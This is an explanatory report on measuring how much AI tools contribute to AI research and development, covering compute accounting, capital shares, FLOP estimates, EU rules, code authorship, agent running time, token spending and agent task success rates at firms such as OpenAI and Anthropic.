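The account should include AI tools bought from other companies, measured in hours or tasks if the supplier provides those figures and in money if not. Otherwise, a developer whose engineers switched from its own coding agent to a rival's would appear to be using less AI, even though the work hadn't changed. The agent would run on the rival's chips, so the developer's internal inference would fall. One argument for leaving these tools out is that the developer can't check the supplier's records, but its invoices show how much it spent.

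Bought-in data is harder to account for because the developer may not know whether the supplier paid people to write it, generated it with a model, or had people correct a model's drafts. The developer can require a breakdown in the contract. If the supplier refuses, the developer should enter "unknown" in the account, because entering zero would reward the developer for hiring suppliers that keep poor records.

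Open models, which anyone can download and run, can enter the account in two ways. A developer may use one as a tool, for instance to filter data. The model then runs on the developer's own chips, and its compute counts as internal inference, like that of any other AI tool. A developer may also take an open model as the starting point for its successor model and train it further. Suppose the further training takes 10 units of compute and running agents takes another 2, while the original maker used 100 units to train the open model. Agents then account for 17% of the developer's own compute, but less than 2% of a total that includes the original training. Neither figure measures the original maker's use of agents.

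The developer should report its own compute and name the model it started from. It could add that model's training compute in a note, if the maker has published it. Readers could then see why the 17% isn't comparable with the figure for a company that trained its model from scratch.

### Capital share

Since staff, chips and suppliers all cost money, it is tempting to do the whole account in dollars. Chan and colleagues propose a measure called the capital share:

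capital share = compute costs for research and development ÷ total research and development spending × 100

Total spending includes labour, compute and other costs. If a developer spends $80 million on compute and $20 million on staff, and has no other costs, its capital share is 80%. This share should rise as AI tools take over work from people and spending shifts from salaries to compute.

The capital share is easy to calculate but hard to interpret. A company whose researchers had never used an agent could still have a capital share of 80%, because the compute bill includes every training run that people designed themselves. The share can also rise simply because the company is growing. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, not all of it for research, and that its compute spending is growing fourfold a year.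 If the developer in the example quadrupled its compute bill and doubled its wage bill, its capital share would rise from 80% to 89% even if AI tools did no more of the work.

The capital share also depends on prices. If the cost of compute halved and nothing else changed, the same developer's capital share would drop to 67%. Wasted compute raises the share. If the developer records a subscription to a rival's coding agent under "other costs", using more AI lowers its capital share.

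Chan and colleagues suggest reading the capital share alongside the breakdown of compute by use, which separates inference from training. This helps a good deal, but most of the information then comes from the breakdown rather than the capital share.

### Labour further up the supply chain

The capital share also counts none of a dollar of compute as labour, even though people designed the chips, built the data centre and maintain the power lines. Philip Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI and Stanford University, uses a measure called the network-adjusted capital share, which traces each dollar, apart from what goes in taxes, back through the supply chain to either workers or the owners of capital.

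On Epoch AI's podcast, he explained it with a cup of coffee and some invented prices. A customer pays $5. The café pays $1 to its staff, keeps $1 for its owners and spends $3 on beans, cups, electricity and other inputs. The café records the $3 as a cost of doing business, but some of it pays farm workers and some pays for a tractor, and part of the tractor's price goes to the people who built it. Nobody could finish tracing these payments by hand, because the amounts keep shrinking but never reach zero.

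A shortcut is to assume that every supplier divides its income in the same proportions as the café, with 20% for labour, 20% for owners and 60% for inputs. If L is the share of each dollar of sales that ultimately pays for labour, then L = 0.2 + 0.6L, which gives L = 0.5. Half the price of the coffee therefore pays for labour, although only a fifth goes to the café's staff.

Real industries differ, so economists write one such equation for each industry and solve them together. If *d* lists the direct labour in a dollar of each industry's sales, and the matrix *A* holds what each industry spends on every other industry's products per dollar of sales, the total labour shares are ℓ = (I − A)⁻¹*d*, where I is the identity matrix. The data come from input-output tables, which the US Bureau of Economic Analysis and the OECD compile.

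The same reasoning applies to AI development. Take the developer that spends 20% of its budget on direct labour and 80% on compute, and suppose that each dollar of compute carries 40 cents of labour from further up the supply chain. Then:

labour share = 0.20 + (0.80 × 0.40) = 0.52

The labour share is 52%, not 20%, and the network-adjusted capital share is 48% instead of 80%.

The 40 cents is an assumption, though it may be a reasonable one. Trammell told Dwarkesh Patel that computer and electronic products made in the United States have had a stable network-adjusted capital share of about 50%. If the other half all went to labour, the developer's labour share would be 60%. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) tracks a version of this measure and found in July that the figure for electronics was flat or falling slightly, while the ordinary capital share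 for the whole economy was still rising.

These figures are a rough guide to AI compute at best. The detailed data on semiconductors come out only every five years. A dollar of compute also pays for electricity and buildings, which the electronics figure doesn't cover. *A Value Chain Approach to Measuring the U.S. Production Structure* (Samuels and Senel, 2026) traces labour and capital through supply chains in more detail, but it follows value added in the United States, and much of the work of making AI chips takes place in Asia.

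Nvidia designs chips and has other companies manufacture them. *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026), a report from Epoch AI, finds that official statistics miss most of the income Nvidia generates in the United States. Much of that income is profit, so the 50% figure may well understate the share that goes to owners.

Profits also affect the labour share, even when the work itself doesn't change. Suppose chip suppliers raise their margins and the developer's compute bill rises from $80 million to $120 million. The same people do the same work for the same pay, both at the developer and at its suppliers. But the labour share falls from 52% to 37%, because labour is still $52 million while the total has risen to $140 million.

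If a product's network-adjusted capital share reached 100%, its whole supply chain could keep running without human labour. The measure is useful for tracking how close the chip industry is to that point. It is much less useful for finding out what AI tools contributed to a particular model, because it puts agents in the same category as chip-making machines and office buildings.

### Why tracing AI labour has to stop somewhere

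People also made the AI tools, so it might seem fair to trace the tools' work back as well. Suppose AI does 40% of the work on every generation of models and people do 60%. People get 60% of the credit for the newest model directly. They also did 60% of the work on the model that supplied the other 40%, which earns them another 0.4 × 0.6 = 24%. The generation before that adds 9.6%, and so on:

0.6 + 0.24 + 0.096 + … = 0.6 ÷ (1 − 0.4) = 1

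People end up with all the credit and AI tools with none. The same thing happens if AI does 90% of the work on each generation, only more slowly:

| Generations counted | Human credit if AI does 40% of each | Human credit if AI does 90% of each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 10% |
| 2 | 84% | 19% |
| 3 | 93.6% | 27.1% |
| No limit | 100% | 100% |

The real chain is finite, but it leads back to a model that people made without AI tools, so the total credited to people is still exactly 100%. A figure that is always 100% can't show whether AI is doing more of the work than it did last year, though one could defend it as a statement about origins, since there would be no AI tools if people had not built the first ones.

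Trammell's calculation doesn't have this problem, because money that reaches the owners of capital stays with them. In the coffee example, owners keep 20 cents of every dollar at each step, and these payments add up to half of the total. In the sum above, no money stays with the AI tools, because their whole share passes to whoever made them.

The account must state how far back it traces contributions. For labour, the most useful boundary is to count only work done within the period the account covers. If an agent debugs a training run in March, the account for that period credits the work to the agent, regardless of who built it. It excludes the compute used to train the agent's model, because an earlier account already includes that compute and counting it again would be double counting. For data and other purchased work, the developer can trace back one step, to what its direct suppliers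 did. It can report labour further up the chip supply chain as a separate figure, along with the year of the tables it used.

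## Measuring compute and dividing it between people and AI tools

Once a developer has drawn its boundary, it has to measure the compute inside and decide how much of it to credit to AI tools. The measuring is mostly routine, but how to divide the compute is much less settled, and the same records can give AI tools a share of 5% or 100%.

### Job logs and accelerator-hours

Developers schedule work on their chips as jobs, such as a training run or an hour of agent activity. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a way to check whether AI companies have slowed down. It starts with a log entry for every job, which records the hours used, the type of chip and the time window. For a research job, the entry also records the owner, code and datasets, and links to the agent that started the job and to any jobs or agents the job started. For internal inference, it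 records the model, the number of tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) and any research jobs the model launched.

The links are the most useful part for dividing compute. Agents often work under a researcher's account, so if a log records only the account, all the agents' experiments would be counted as the researcher's. That error would be hard to correct months later.

Some chips sit idle part of the time because they are spares, are being repaired or have only just arrived. Dean and Larsen want developers to estimate these idle hours separately. Suppose a developer rents 54 million accelerator-hours over six months and 4 million of them are idle, leaving 50 million working hours. If its agents ran for 2.5 million hours, their share is 5% of the working hours or 4.6% of the rented hours. The difference is small here, but it would be larger if the developer had just received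 a large new cluster.

Hours on different chips also need converting to a common unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100. If the agents' 2.5 million hours were all on old chips and everything else ran on chips 2.5 times as fast, the agents' share would drop from 5% to about 2%. The right conversion ratio depends on the work, because chips generating text often wait for data from memory, so a chip with 2.5 times the arithmetic speed may produce text only slightly faster. Dean and Larsen propose that companies publish the ratios they use.

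### Converting hours to FLOP

Regulators usually define the size of a training run in FLOP. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the standard conversion:

C = N × L × H × U

C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of chips, L is how long they ran, in seconds, and H is the peak speed of one chip, in FLOP per second. U is utilisation, the fraction of the peak speed that the chips achieve on average. If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer calculates the compute for each period separately and adds the results.

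Suppose the developer's final pre-training run took 15 million of its 50 million hours, on 10,000 chips for 1,500 hours. Each chip could perform at most 10¹⁵ operations per second and achieved 40% of that. The run then used:

10,000 × (1,500 × 3,600) × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Utilisation is the least certain number in this calculation. The Commission's examples assume 50%. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15–35% for pre-training. For reinforcement learning, they give 5–20% in the main text and 1–10% in the appendix, a 20-fold range between the lowest and highest figures.

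Common monitoring software reports "utilisation" as the percentage of time a chip was doing anything at all. A chip can be busy 95% of the time and still reach only 40% of its peak speed. If the developer put 95% into the formula, it would get 5.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than twice the true figure.

The peak speed is uncertain too, because chips work faster with less precise numbers. Denain and Wu use a peak of 989 trillion operations per second for numbers stored in 16 bits and 1,513 trillion for numbers stored in 8 bits. If a run used 8-bit numbers throughout and the developer applied the 16-bit speed by mistake, its compute estimate would be about 35% too low. Many runs mix the two formats, so no single peak speed is right for them. The Commission tells developers to count all operations equally, whatever their precision, but developers still have to work out how many operations there were.

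Accelerator-hours on a common type of chip are a better unit than FLOP for comparing the compute used by agents and training runs. Suppose agents use 5% of the accelerator-hours at 10% utilisation, while everything else runs at 30%. The agents' share of FLOP is only 1.7%, even though they made 5% of the accelerator-hours unavailable for other work. FLOP are best kept for measuring the size of a training run.

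### Checking against model size and data

A developer can check its FLOP figure without looking at its chips at all. For large "dense" language models, which use all their parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on every token, training compute is roughly:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The model processes each token in a forward pass, which takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many operations, so each token takes about six operations per parameter in total. If the developer's model has 200 billion parameters and was trained on 18 trillion tokens, the formula gives 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the same as the hardware estimate.

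The two estimates may agree only because engineers often calculate utilisation from tokens processed per second and the same factor of six. In that case they must agree, even if the parameter and token counts are wrong. The check is useful only if utilisation comes from an independent source, such as counters on the chips. Those counters can read up to about a third higher than the formula, because many training runs repeat part of the forward pass to save memory. The Commission lets developers leave out these repeated operations.

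Another easy mistake is to count each token once when the model trained on it many times. One model in the Commission's examples trained on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, so D should be about 10 trillion.

The formula fails for several kinds of model and training:

- Sparse models, often called mixture-of-experts models, use only some of their parameters for each token. If a model has 1 trillion parameters and uses 50 billion at a time, putting the total into the formula makes the answer 20 times too high. The number in use gives a reasonable estimate.
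- Models that read very long texts do extra work comparing tokens with one another, which the formula ignores. The paper that introduced this approximation, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan and colleagues, 2020), shows that the extra work is small if the text is short compared with twelve times the width of the model's layers. At a width of 12,000, it would roughly double the total for texts of 144,000 tokens. The Commission's version of this condition compares the length of the text with the number of parameters, which is probably a slip, since practically every modern language model would pass.
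- In reinforcement learning, the model has to write its attempts before it can learn from them. Writing takes about two operations per parameter per token, including for attempts that the developer throws away. Suppose the model writes four attempts of equal length and trains on one. That takes (4 × 2) + 6 = 14 operations per parameter for each token of training, so the formula misses more than half of the work. It also leaves out the grader.

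### What counts under EU rules

A developer also needs a rule for which computation to include. The European Commission wrote its guidelines because some duties under the EU's AI Act depend on training compute. The Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP pose systemic risk, and their developers have to assess and reduce it. The guidelines, published in July 2025, are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

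For the systemic-risk threshold, developers should generally count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. This includes the compute used to generate synthetic data, meaning training data produced by a model, unless the data are publicly accessible. Compute used to generate data that the developer discarded also counts. If a model generates 100 samples and the developer trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts, because the developer needed all of them to find the best ten.

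Developers may leave out:

- synthetic data that anyone can access
- evaluations and other tests that don't improve the model
- research that helped only through "lessons learnt by humans", including failed experiments in making synthetic data
- the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers
- the training of a parent model used in distillation, where one model learns from another's outputs.

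Suppose a developer spent 100 units of compute training a large model last year. It now uses 3 units to generate private training data with that model and 10 units to train a smaller model on that data. The smaller model's training compute is 13 units, of which 3 are a contribution from an AI tool. The 13 units exclude the original 100, and an account of AI contributions would exclude them too, to avoid double counting. But if the developer had trained the large model's parameters further, the new model's training compute would include the 100 units under the guidelines.

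The compute used to generate synthetic data is hard to assign to a single model, because a developer may generate a dataset for one model, filter it for a second and mix part of it into a third. The developer can still record the compute when it generates the data and attach that figure to the dataset, so that it can trace every later model that uses the data back to that compute.

The exemption is for lessons learnt by humans, but agents can now run an experiment, read the result and change the training recipe themselves. Read literally, the exemption wouldn't cover such an experiment, so its compute would count towards the total under the general rule. The Commission probably didn't intend this, but the question could become important if agents run most of the experiments. Neither the list of inclusions nor the list of exemptions mentions the compute used to run coding agents.

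Developers may estimate compute by any method, as long as they judge their estimate to be accurate to within 30% and document their assumptions. A reported 10²⁵ FLOP could therefore be anything from 0.7 to 1.3 × 10²⁵. The agents' share of compute is less sensitive to these errors than the total is. Suppose the reported share is 5%. If the agents' compute is known exactly and everything else is 30% lower or higher than reported, the true share is 7.0% or 3.9%. If both figures are wrong by the same percentage in the same direction, the share doesn't change.

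### How much goes on final training runs

Outsiders can only estimate how most companies divide their compute. The best-known estimate is Epoch AI's for OpenAI in 2024, which draws on documents that OpenAI showed investors that September. The documents put training compute at $3 billion and compute for serving customers at $1.8 billion. They also listed $1 billion for research compute, which was one year's share of a cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, so it counted $2 billion for research and $5 billion for research and training together.

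Epoch AI then estimated what it cost to train the models that OpenAI released. For GPT-4.5, the researchers assumed a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 chips, a run of 90 to 165 days and a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The lowest values give a cost of $130 million, and the highest give $1.2 billion. For other models, they started from estimates of FLOP. Their central estimate for all the final runs was about $500 million, or 10% of the $5 billion. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI did not release.

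These numbers are rough. The documents included projections for the last quarter of 2024, and OpenAI has not explained how it separates research from training. If it had spread the research cost over three years instead of two, final runs would have made up about 8%. Still, the general pattern is probably right, because Denain and Wu found something similar at two Chinese companies that published their spending when they went public. Final runs made up 12.3% of research compute spending at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. Much of MiniMax's figure comes from one video model whose cost is very uncertain. Without that model's final run, the figure would be 12.2%.

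The final runs' share of spending also understates their share of FLOP, because experiments lose more chip time to crashes, debugging and waiting. If OpenAI's final runs reached 35% utilisation and everything else reached 15%, the final runs' 10% of spending would account for about 20% of the FLOP.

The 2024 split is now out of date. Epoch AI cites a projection that OpenAI's research and training compute would grow to about $9 billion in 2025, and it later put the company's commitments for all compute in 2026 at about $50 billion. The 2024 estimate suggests that most research compute goes into experiments and other preparatory work, where it is hardest to separate what agents did from what people did. It doesn't show how much of that year's compute AI tools used.

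### Dividing a run that people and agents shaped

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a new way of filtering data helps, and an agent designs 40 small training runs and launches them overnight. Anyone dividing compute between people and AI tools has to attribute the compute for those runs to the researcher, to the agent or partly to each.

Factories have a similar problem when one process makes several products. The international standard ISO 14044 covers life-cycle assessment, which adds up a product's environmental effects from raw materials to disposal. It sets an order of preference for dividing the inputs:

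1. Avoid dividing them if possible, either by splitting the process into parts that each serve one product or by widening the study to cover the extra products.
2. Otherwise, divide them by physical cause, which means by how the inputs change when the amount of each product changes.
3. If that can't be done, use some other relationship, such as the products' prices.

The parts have to add up to the original total. If more than one method seems suitable, the assessor has to test how much the choice affects the result.

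The standard divides inputs between products, whereas an AI developer wants to divide them between the people and agents who did the work. The standard's order for trying methods is still sensible, but following it does not prove that the answer is correct.

Good logs often make the process easy to split. They record the agent's running time separately from the experiments it launched. If the researcher specified some of the runs in detail and the agent only submitted them, the developer can credit those runs to the researcher. This requires adding a field to the ones Dean and Larsen propose, to record who chose the settings. For runs that can't be split, a developer could report a "joint" category, which is similar to widening the study.

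If joint runs have to be divided, each party can be credited with the compute it caused. Suppose a researcher planned ten runs and an AI agent added 30 of the same size. The agent caused three quarters of the compute. If the agent had instead chosen better settings for the original ten runs, it would have caused none, even though the experiment might have failed without its help. That is acceptable for an input share, which is only meant to track compute. But the rule fails when an agent saves compute, for instance by stopping hopeless runs early, because its share would then be negative.

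Dividing an experiment's compute in proportion to what the researcher and the agent cost is a last resort, because the shares change with prices even when the work stays the same. If the researcher's time cost $300 and running the agent cost $100, the agent would be credited with 25% of the compute. If the price of running the agent then halved, its share would fall to 14%.

### One developer's six months

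The developer with 50 million accelerator-hours used them as follows:

| Use of compute | Accelerator-hours (millions) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Final pre-training | 15 | 30% |
| Reinforcement learning | 10 | 20% |
| Experiments | 17.5 | 35% |
| Synthetic data and AI graders | 4 | 8% |
| Internal agents | 2.5 | 5% |
| Evaluation | 1 | 2% |

The AI tools' share depends on the allocation rule:

| Compute credited to AI tools | Calculation | AI share |
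|---|---|---|
| Running the agents | 5 | 5% |
| The above, plus synthetic data and graders | 5 + 8 | 13% |
| The above, plus experiments that agents launched (60% of experiment compute) | 13 + (0.6 × 35) | 34% |
| Every run that uses mostly AI-written code | All uses | 100% |

The 5% figure is the easiest to check, but it leaves out the models that write training data and grade answers in the background. The 13% figure is the best headline input share because it includes those models and so covers all the compute used to run AI tools to build the new model.

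The 34% figure covers compute that agents directed as well as compute that they used. It is worth reporting under a separate name because it shows how much of the company's most valuable resource agents control. It is also easier to get wrong, partly because an agent may launch a run without exercising any judgement. The 60% also has to be a share of compute, because agents might launch 90% of the experiments and still use very little compute if theirs are small.

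Suppose the developer looks more closely at the 21 points of experiment compute that its agents launched. People fully specified six of those points, agents designed ten, and the remaining five were joint. Agents caused three of the joint points by adding runs to a researcher's plan. Agents then get credit for 13 points instead of 21, and the total falls from 34% to 26%.

The 100% figure is almost useless. Under that rule, the AI share would have been 0% when AI wrote 49% of the code for every run and 100% when it wrote 51%, and it could not have risen further however much more work the agents took on. A report on how much code AI wrote should give that percentage directly.

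This developer uses half its compute for final pre-training and reinforcement learning, far more than OpenAI's estimated 10% for final runs in 2024. If those two uses together took 10% and experiments took 75%, with the other uses unchanged, the shares under the same rules would still be 5% and 13%, but the share including agent-launched experiments would be 58%.

None of these percentages measures how much of the work AI did or how much sooner the model was ready. If a new model could do the same agent work with half the compute, the 5% would fall to 2.6%. This percentage, like the capital share, can move in the opposite direction from automation.

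### Counting reinforcement-learning samples

The 13% leaves out the attempts that the successor model writes during reinforcement learning. Dean and Larsen class these samples as internal inference, along with coding agents and evaluations. If the developer did the same and credited them to AI, the effect would depend on how much of the reinforcement-learning compute went on writing them:

| Part of reinforcement-learning compute spent on samples | Points added | 13% becomes | 34% becomes |
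|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 5 | 18% | 39% |
| Half | 10 | 23% | 44% |
| Three quarters | 15 | 28% | 49% |

Writing samples can take a large share of compute even if the model trains on every sample it writes. Writing then uses two of every eight FLOP, but it takes two thirds of the chip time if the chips reach 5% utilisation while writing and 30% while training. That would double the AI share from 13% to about 26%.

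The developer should report these samples on a separate line and leave them out of the headline figure. The model that writes them is the one in training, so it isn't a tool from an earlier generation, and its attempts are part of how it learns. Counting them would also raise the AI share whenever a developer moved compute from pre-training to reinforcement learning, even if people still made every decision. Samples from an earlier model belong with synthetic data, and a grader is an AI tool whichever model wrote the answers.

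### What Anthropic has published

Anthropic published partial information about its own compute in September 2026. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents compute allocation as one of three things frontier developers should measure. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that the company called compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

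Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) reports figures for one week, from 13 to 20 July. Safety work used 6% of the compute for AI research and development, and 12% of the compute that AI agents directed.

Both figures are probably too low. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that Anthropic counted work that helped safety and capabilities equally as capabilities work. Anthropic also acknowledges, in Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, that compute undercounts safety effort because some safety research depends more on people. A single week may also not be typical. If a large training run had started the following Monday, the safety share could have fallen sharply even if safety projects had kept all their chips.

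The two percentages do put a limit on how much compute the agents directed. Call their share of research compute *s*, and let *h* be the part of the remaining compute that went to safety. If the agents' compute is part of the same total, then:

0.12*s* + *h*(1 − *s*) = 0.06

Since *h* can't be negative, *s* can't be more than 50%, or about 57% in the worst case for rounding. Agents directed 25% of the total if 4% of the remaining compute went to safety, and about 14% if 5% did.

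## Counting the labour of people and agents

Compute logs record how much processing power agents used, but not how much work they did. Companies have long counted people's labour in working days. This is harder for agents, because one researcher can have several running at once, day and night. Developers have therefore used other units, including lines of code, running time, tokens and the time a person would have needed. These units can give very different totals for the same work.

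### Who wrote the code

Programmers save their changes in batches called commits. Coding agents often tag a commit with the model's name as a co-author. These tags are easy to collect, but each one covers a whole commit, even if a person wrote half of it. Code that someone copies from a chat window has no tag.

A code editor can log how many characters people type and how many they accept from AI suggestions. In 2024, Google defined the AI share of its code as accepted characters divided by accepted plus typed characters. This measure works well for suggestions that finish a line, but it can miss code that agents write outside the editor.

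In January 2026, the coding-tool company Cursor proposed Agent Trace, a common format for recording whether people or AI wrote a piece of code. It labels each range of lines as human, AI, mixed or unknown, and can name the model and link to the conversation behind the code. This would make figures from different tools easier to compare, but companies would still have to decide how much editing turns AI code into mixed code.

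That decision matters a great deal. Suppose an agent writes 100 lines of equal length. An engineer deletes 20, retypes 30 and adds 10 of her own, then merges the remaining 90. The AI share depends on the method:

| Method | Calculation | AI share |
|---|---|---|
| Commit tag | The whole commit counts as AI | 100% |
| Line labels, with mixed lines counted as AI | 80 ÷ 90 | 89% |
| Editor log | 100 ÷ (100 + 40) | 71% |
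| Line labels, with only untouched lines counted as AI | 50 ÷ 90 | 56% |

The companies' published figures also use different definitions, and some are not clearly defined. Chan and colleagues, citing Google's parent company Alphabet, report that AI generated 50% of new code at Google in early 2026. It is unclear whether Alphabet still used the 2024 formula.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in spring 2026 that AI was writing roughly 80% of the company's code. The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company's code* (2026) points out that this could mean AI wrote 80% of the lines or played some part in 80% of the coding work. Brockman also said it was hard to know what percentage AI was not writing, which fits the second meaning better. He has also used 80% to describe the share of typical engineering tasks that models could do after December 2025.

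Anthropic defines its figure more clearly, as the share of code merged into its codebase that Claude wrote. This was more than 80% in May 2026. An amended stock-market filing gives a figure of more than 90% of contributions for September, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). According to the filing, engineers also contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as they did on average in 2024. The company had reported a multiple of eight for the second quarter.

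A reader can check such figures against each other. In 2024 people wrote nearly all of Anthropic's code, so:

human-written code per engineer, compared with 2024 ≈ total multiple × (1 − AI share)

If output per engineer is 45 times its 2024 level and AI writes 90% of the code, each engineer writes 4.5 times as much code by hand as in 2024, which is hard to believe. The AI share would have to be about 98% for engineers to write no more by hand than before. That is possible, since the filing's figure is "more than 90%". Alternatively, one of the filing's figures may count contributions and the other lines of code. The multiple of 45 may also be defined differently from the earlier multiple of eight, because otherwise output per engineer rose more than fivefold in one quarter.

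### Longer code and code nobody needs

AI tools often write more lines of code than a person would for the same task. Thomas Kwa of METR revisited an early 2025 experiment in which METR allowed programmers to use AI on some tasks but not others. The ten programmers who completed both kinds of task added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI, with a central estimate of 1.83 that Kwa calls sketchy. If AI does half the work but its code is twice as long, it writes 67% of the lines.

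Kwa does not think that wordier code explains most of the growth at Anthropic. By the end of 2025, AI was already writing most of the code, and code per person had reached 2.5 times its old level. It then rose to 5.8 times and 8 times that level over the next two quarters. Newer models would have to write far wordier code than their predecessors to explain that rise, and he has heard that they do not.

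Some of the extra code is also barely useful. METR staff have used AI to map how a project's tasks depend on one another, and to redo a project's whole statistical method for one sanity check. They would not have written this code by hand, but it still counts in full if someone merges it.

A count of merged lines leaves out code an agent wrote and threw away, so it misses much of what the agent did, while a count of generated lines includes all the failed attempts. Merged lines are the better measure of output, but a developer should also check how many are still in use after, say, 90 days. If AI-written lines disappear much sooner than human-written ones, the merged count overstates the AI tools' contribution.

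Figures per engineer can also mislead because of how they count engineers. According to Kwa, Anthropic divides by the number of people who contributed code in the past twelve months. Suppose 100 engineers each merge 900 lines a day and 100 occasional contributors each merge 100, for an average of 500. If the occasional contributors stop and drop out of the count, the average rises to 900 although nobody is writing more. Kwa considers this unlikely at Anthropic, but the company could settle the question by publishing the number of contributors.

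### How long agents run

Measuring agents' labour by running time avoids the problem of authorship, because the system that runs an agent can record when it starts and stops. OpenAI used this kind of measure when it reported 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday in mid-August 2026. The agents' total was below the human total before June.

eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that the 3.1 amounts to 24.8 agent-hours for every eight-hour human day, and that it includes agents started by other agents. It also depends on how long people really work. If researchers put in ten hours a day, agents ran for about 2.5 hours per human hour.

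OpenAI's figure for the autumn is 5.7, but it may not be comparable with the August figure. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) describes the autumn figure as agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day, 11 times the figure for May. Calendar days include weekends, so if people work five days in seven, 5.7 per calendar day is about eight per working day, and the growth since August was much faster than it appears from the published figures.

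Anthropic instead reports how many agents were working at any one time, which was about 30,000 in August on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. If that number held around the clock, it would equal 90,000 eight-hour agent-workdays a day. This figure can't be converted into a ratio like OpenAI's without the number of staff who used the platform.

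The main problem with using running time to measure labour is that it includes waiting. An agent that starts a six-hour experiment and checks it every ten minutes may do only a few minutes of work, yet its log could show six hours. A faster model, by contrast, appears to contribute less labour because it finishes the same job in less time. Developers should say whether their figures include time an agent spends waiting. They can also compare running time with the number of tokens and finished tasks. If running time doubles while the other two stay flat, the agents are probably idling or repeating themselves.

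People also run more agents than they could follow closely. Vaughan (2026), summarising a paper by OpenAI, reports that employees at the 99th percentile accumulated 71 hours of agent time a day in June, equivalent to about three agents running non-stop. By mid-October, more than two thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once at some point, and over 10% were running at least 16, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a report on the Russian site iXBT. An hour from the sixteenth agent is probably worth less than an hour from the first, but measuring labour by running time gives them equal weight.

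### Tokens and spending

Tokens come closer to measuring activity, since a waiting agent produces few of them. Multiplying tokens by their price gives a figure in dollars, which makes it possible to add up the use of different models. At OpenAI's list prices, its researchers' use grew quickly between August and October. The September figures below come from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and the others from OpenAI:

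| 2026 | Median researcher, per day | 90th percentile, per day |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-August | Over $600 | Over $7,000 |
| September | $1,500 | $11,000 |
| October | $2,400 | $23,000 |

This fits the estimate by Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

The $2,400 figure is a median, though some news reports call it an average. The average must be higher. In October, a tenth of researchers used at least $23,000 a day and another 40% used at least $2,400. Even if everyone else used nothing, the average would be at least (0.1 × 23,000) + (0.4 × 2,400) = $3,260. Multiplying the median by the number of researchers would therefore give a total that is much too low.

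Prices also change quickly. IT Masters Mag's *OpenAI gasta $7,000 dólares al día por investigador en tokens* cites an index showing that the price of a million tokens fell from over $2 in June to 99 cents in early September. A company that paid those prices and kept its spending flat would have doubled its token use over the summer. Developers should report both tokens and dollars, and could apply one fixed set of prices to every period.

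Token counts are also easy to inflate. Some companies have struggled with "tokenmaxxing", in which people use as many tokens as they can. Uber strongly encouraged its staff to use AI and spent its annual AI budget in four months. Accenture found that non-technical staff accounted for much of its AI spending, partly by turning PDFs into presentations.

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz et al., 2026) reports that the median researcher at OpenAI generated more than 50 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. The increase was 13-fold for the median employee in a legal role, though it is very unlikely that legal staff did 13 times as much legal work. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents For More Work* gives a larger increase for researchers, 124-fold between December and August.

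Tokens are more useful for showing what agents work on. OpenAI sorted its researchers' tokens using Epoch AI's list of research tasks and found growth in every category between January and August. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January. Technical help and the monitoring of training runs also grew notably, while high-level planning remained a very small share. Agents could still have a large influence on plans, because a suggestion to drop a project may take only a sentence.

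The growth in technical help seems to have replaced some human labour. Researchers now post less often in one of the main channels where they ask other teams for support, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that the requests have moved to. Several teams that held office hours for researchers saw attendance fall, and one has stopped holding them. These declines are better evidence than the token count, because they show people asking each other for help less often.

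### How often agents finish the job

None of these units measures whether the agents succeeded. OpenAI therefore used an AI classifier to judge the outcomes of tasks that researchers gave to agents and to estimate how long each task would have taken a person. Between January and July, success rates generally rose for tasks of several lengths. But over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours.

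OpenAI's November update reports how often agents succeeded on their own:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates vary with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models. For broader categories, TechRadar reports success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. An hour of agent time is therefore worth much more in some teams than in others.

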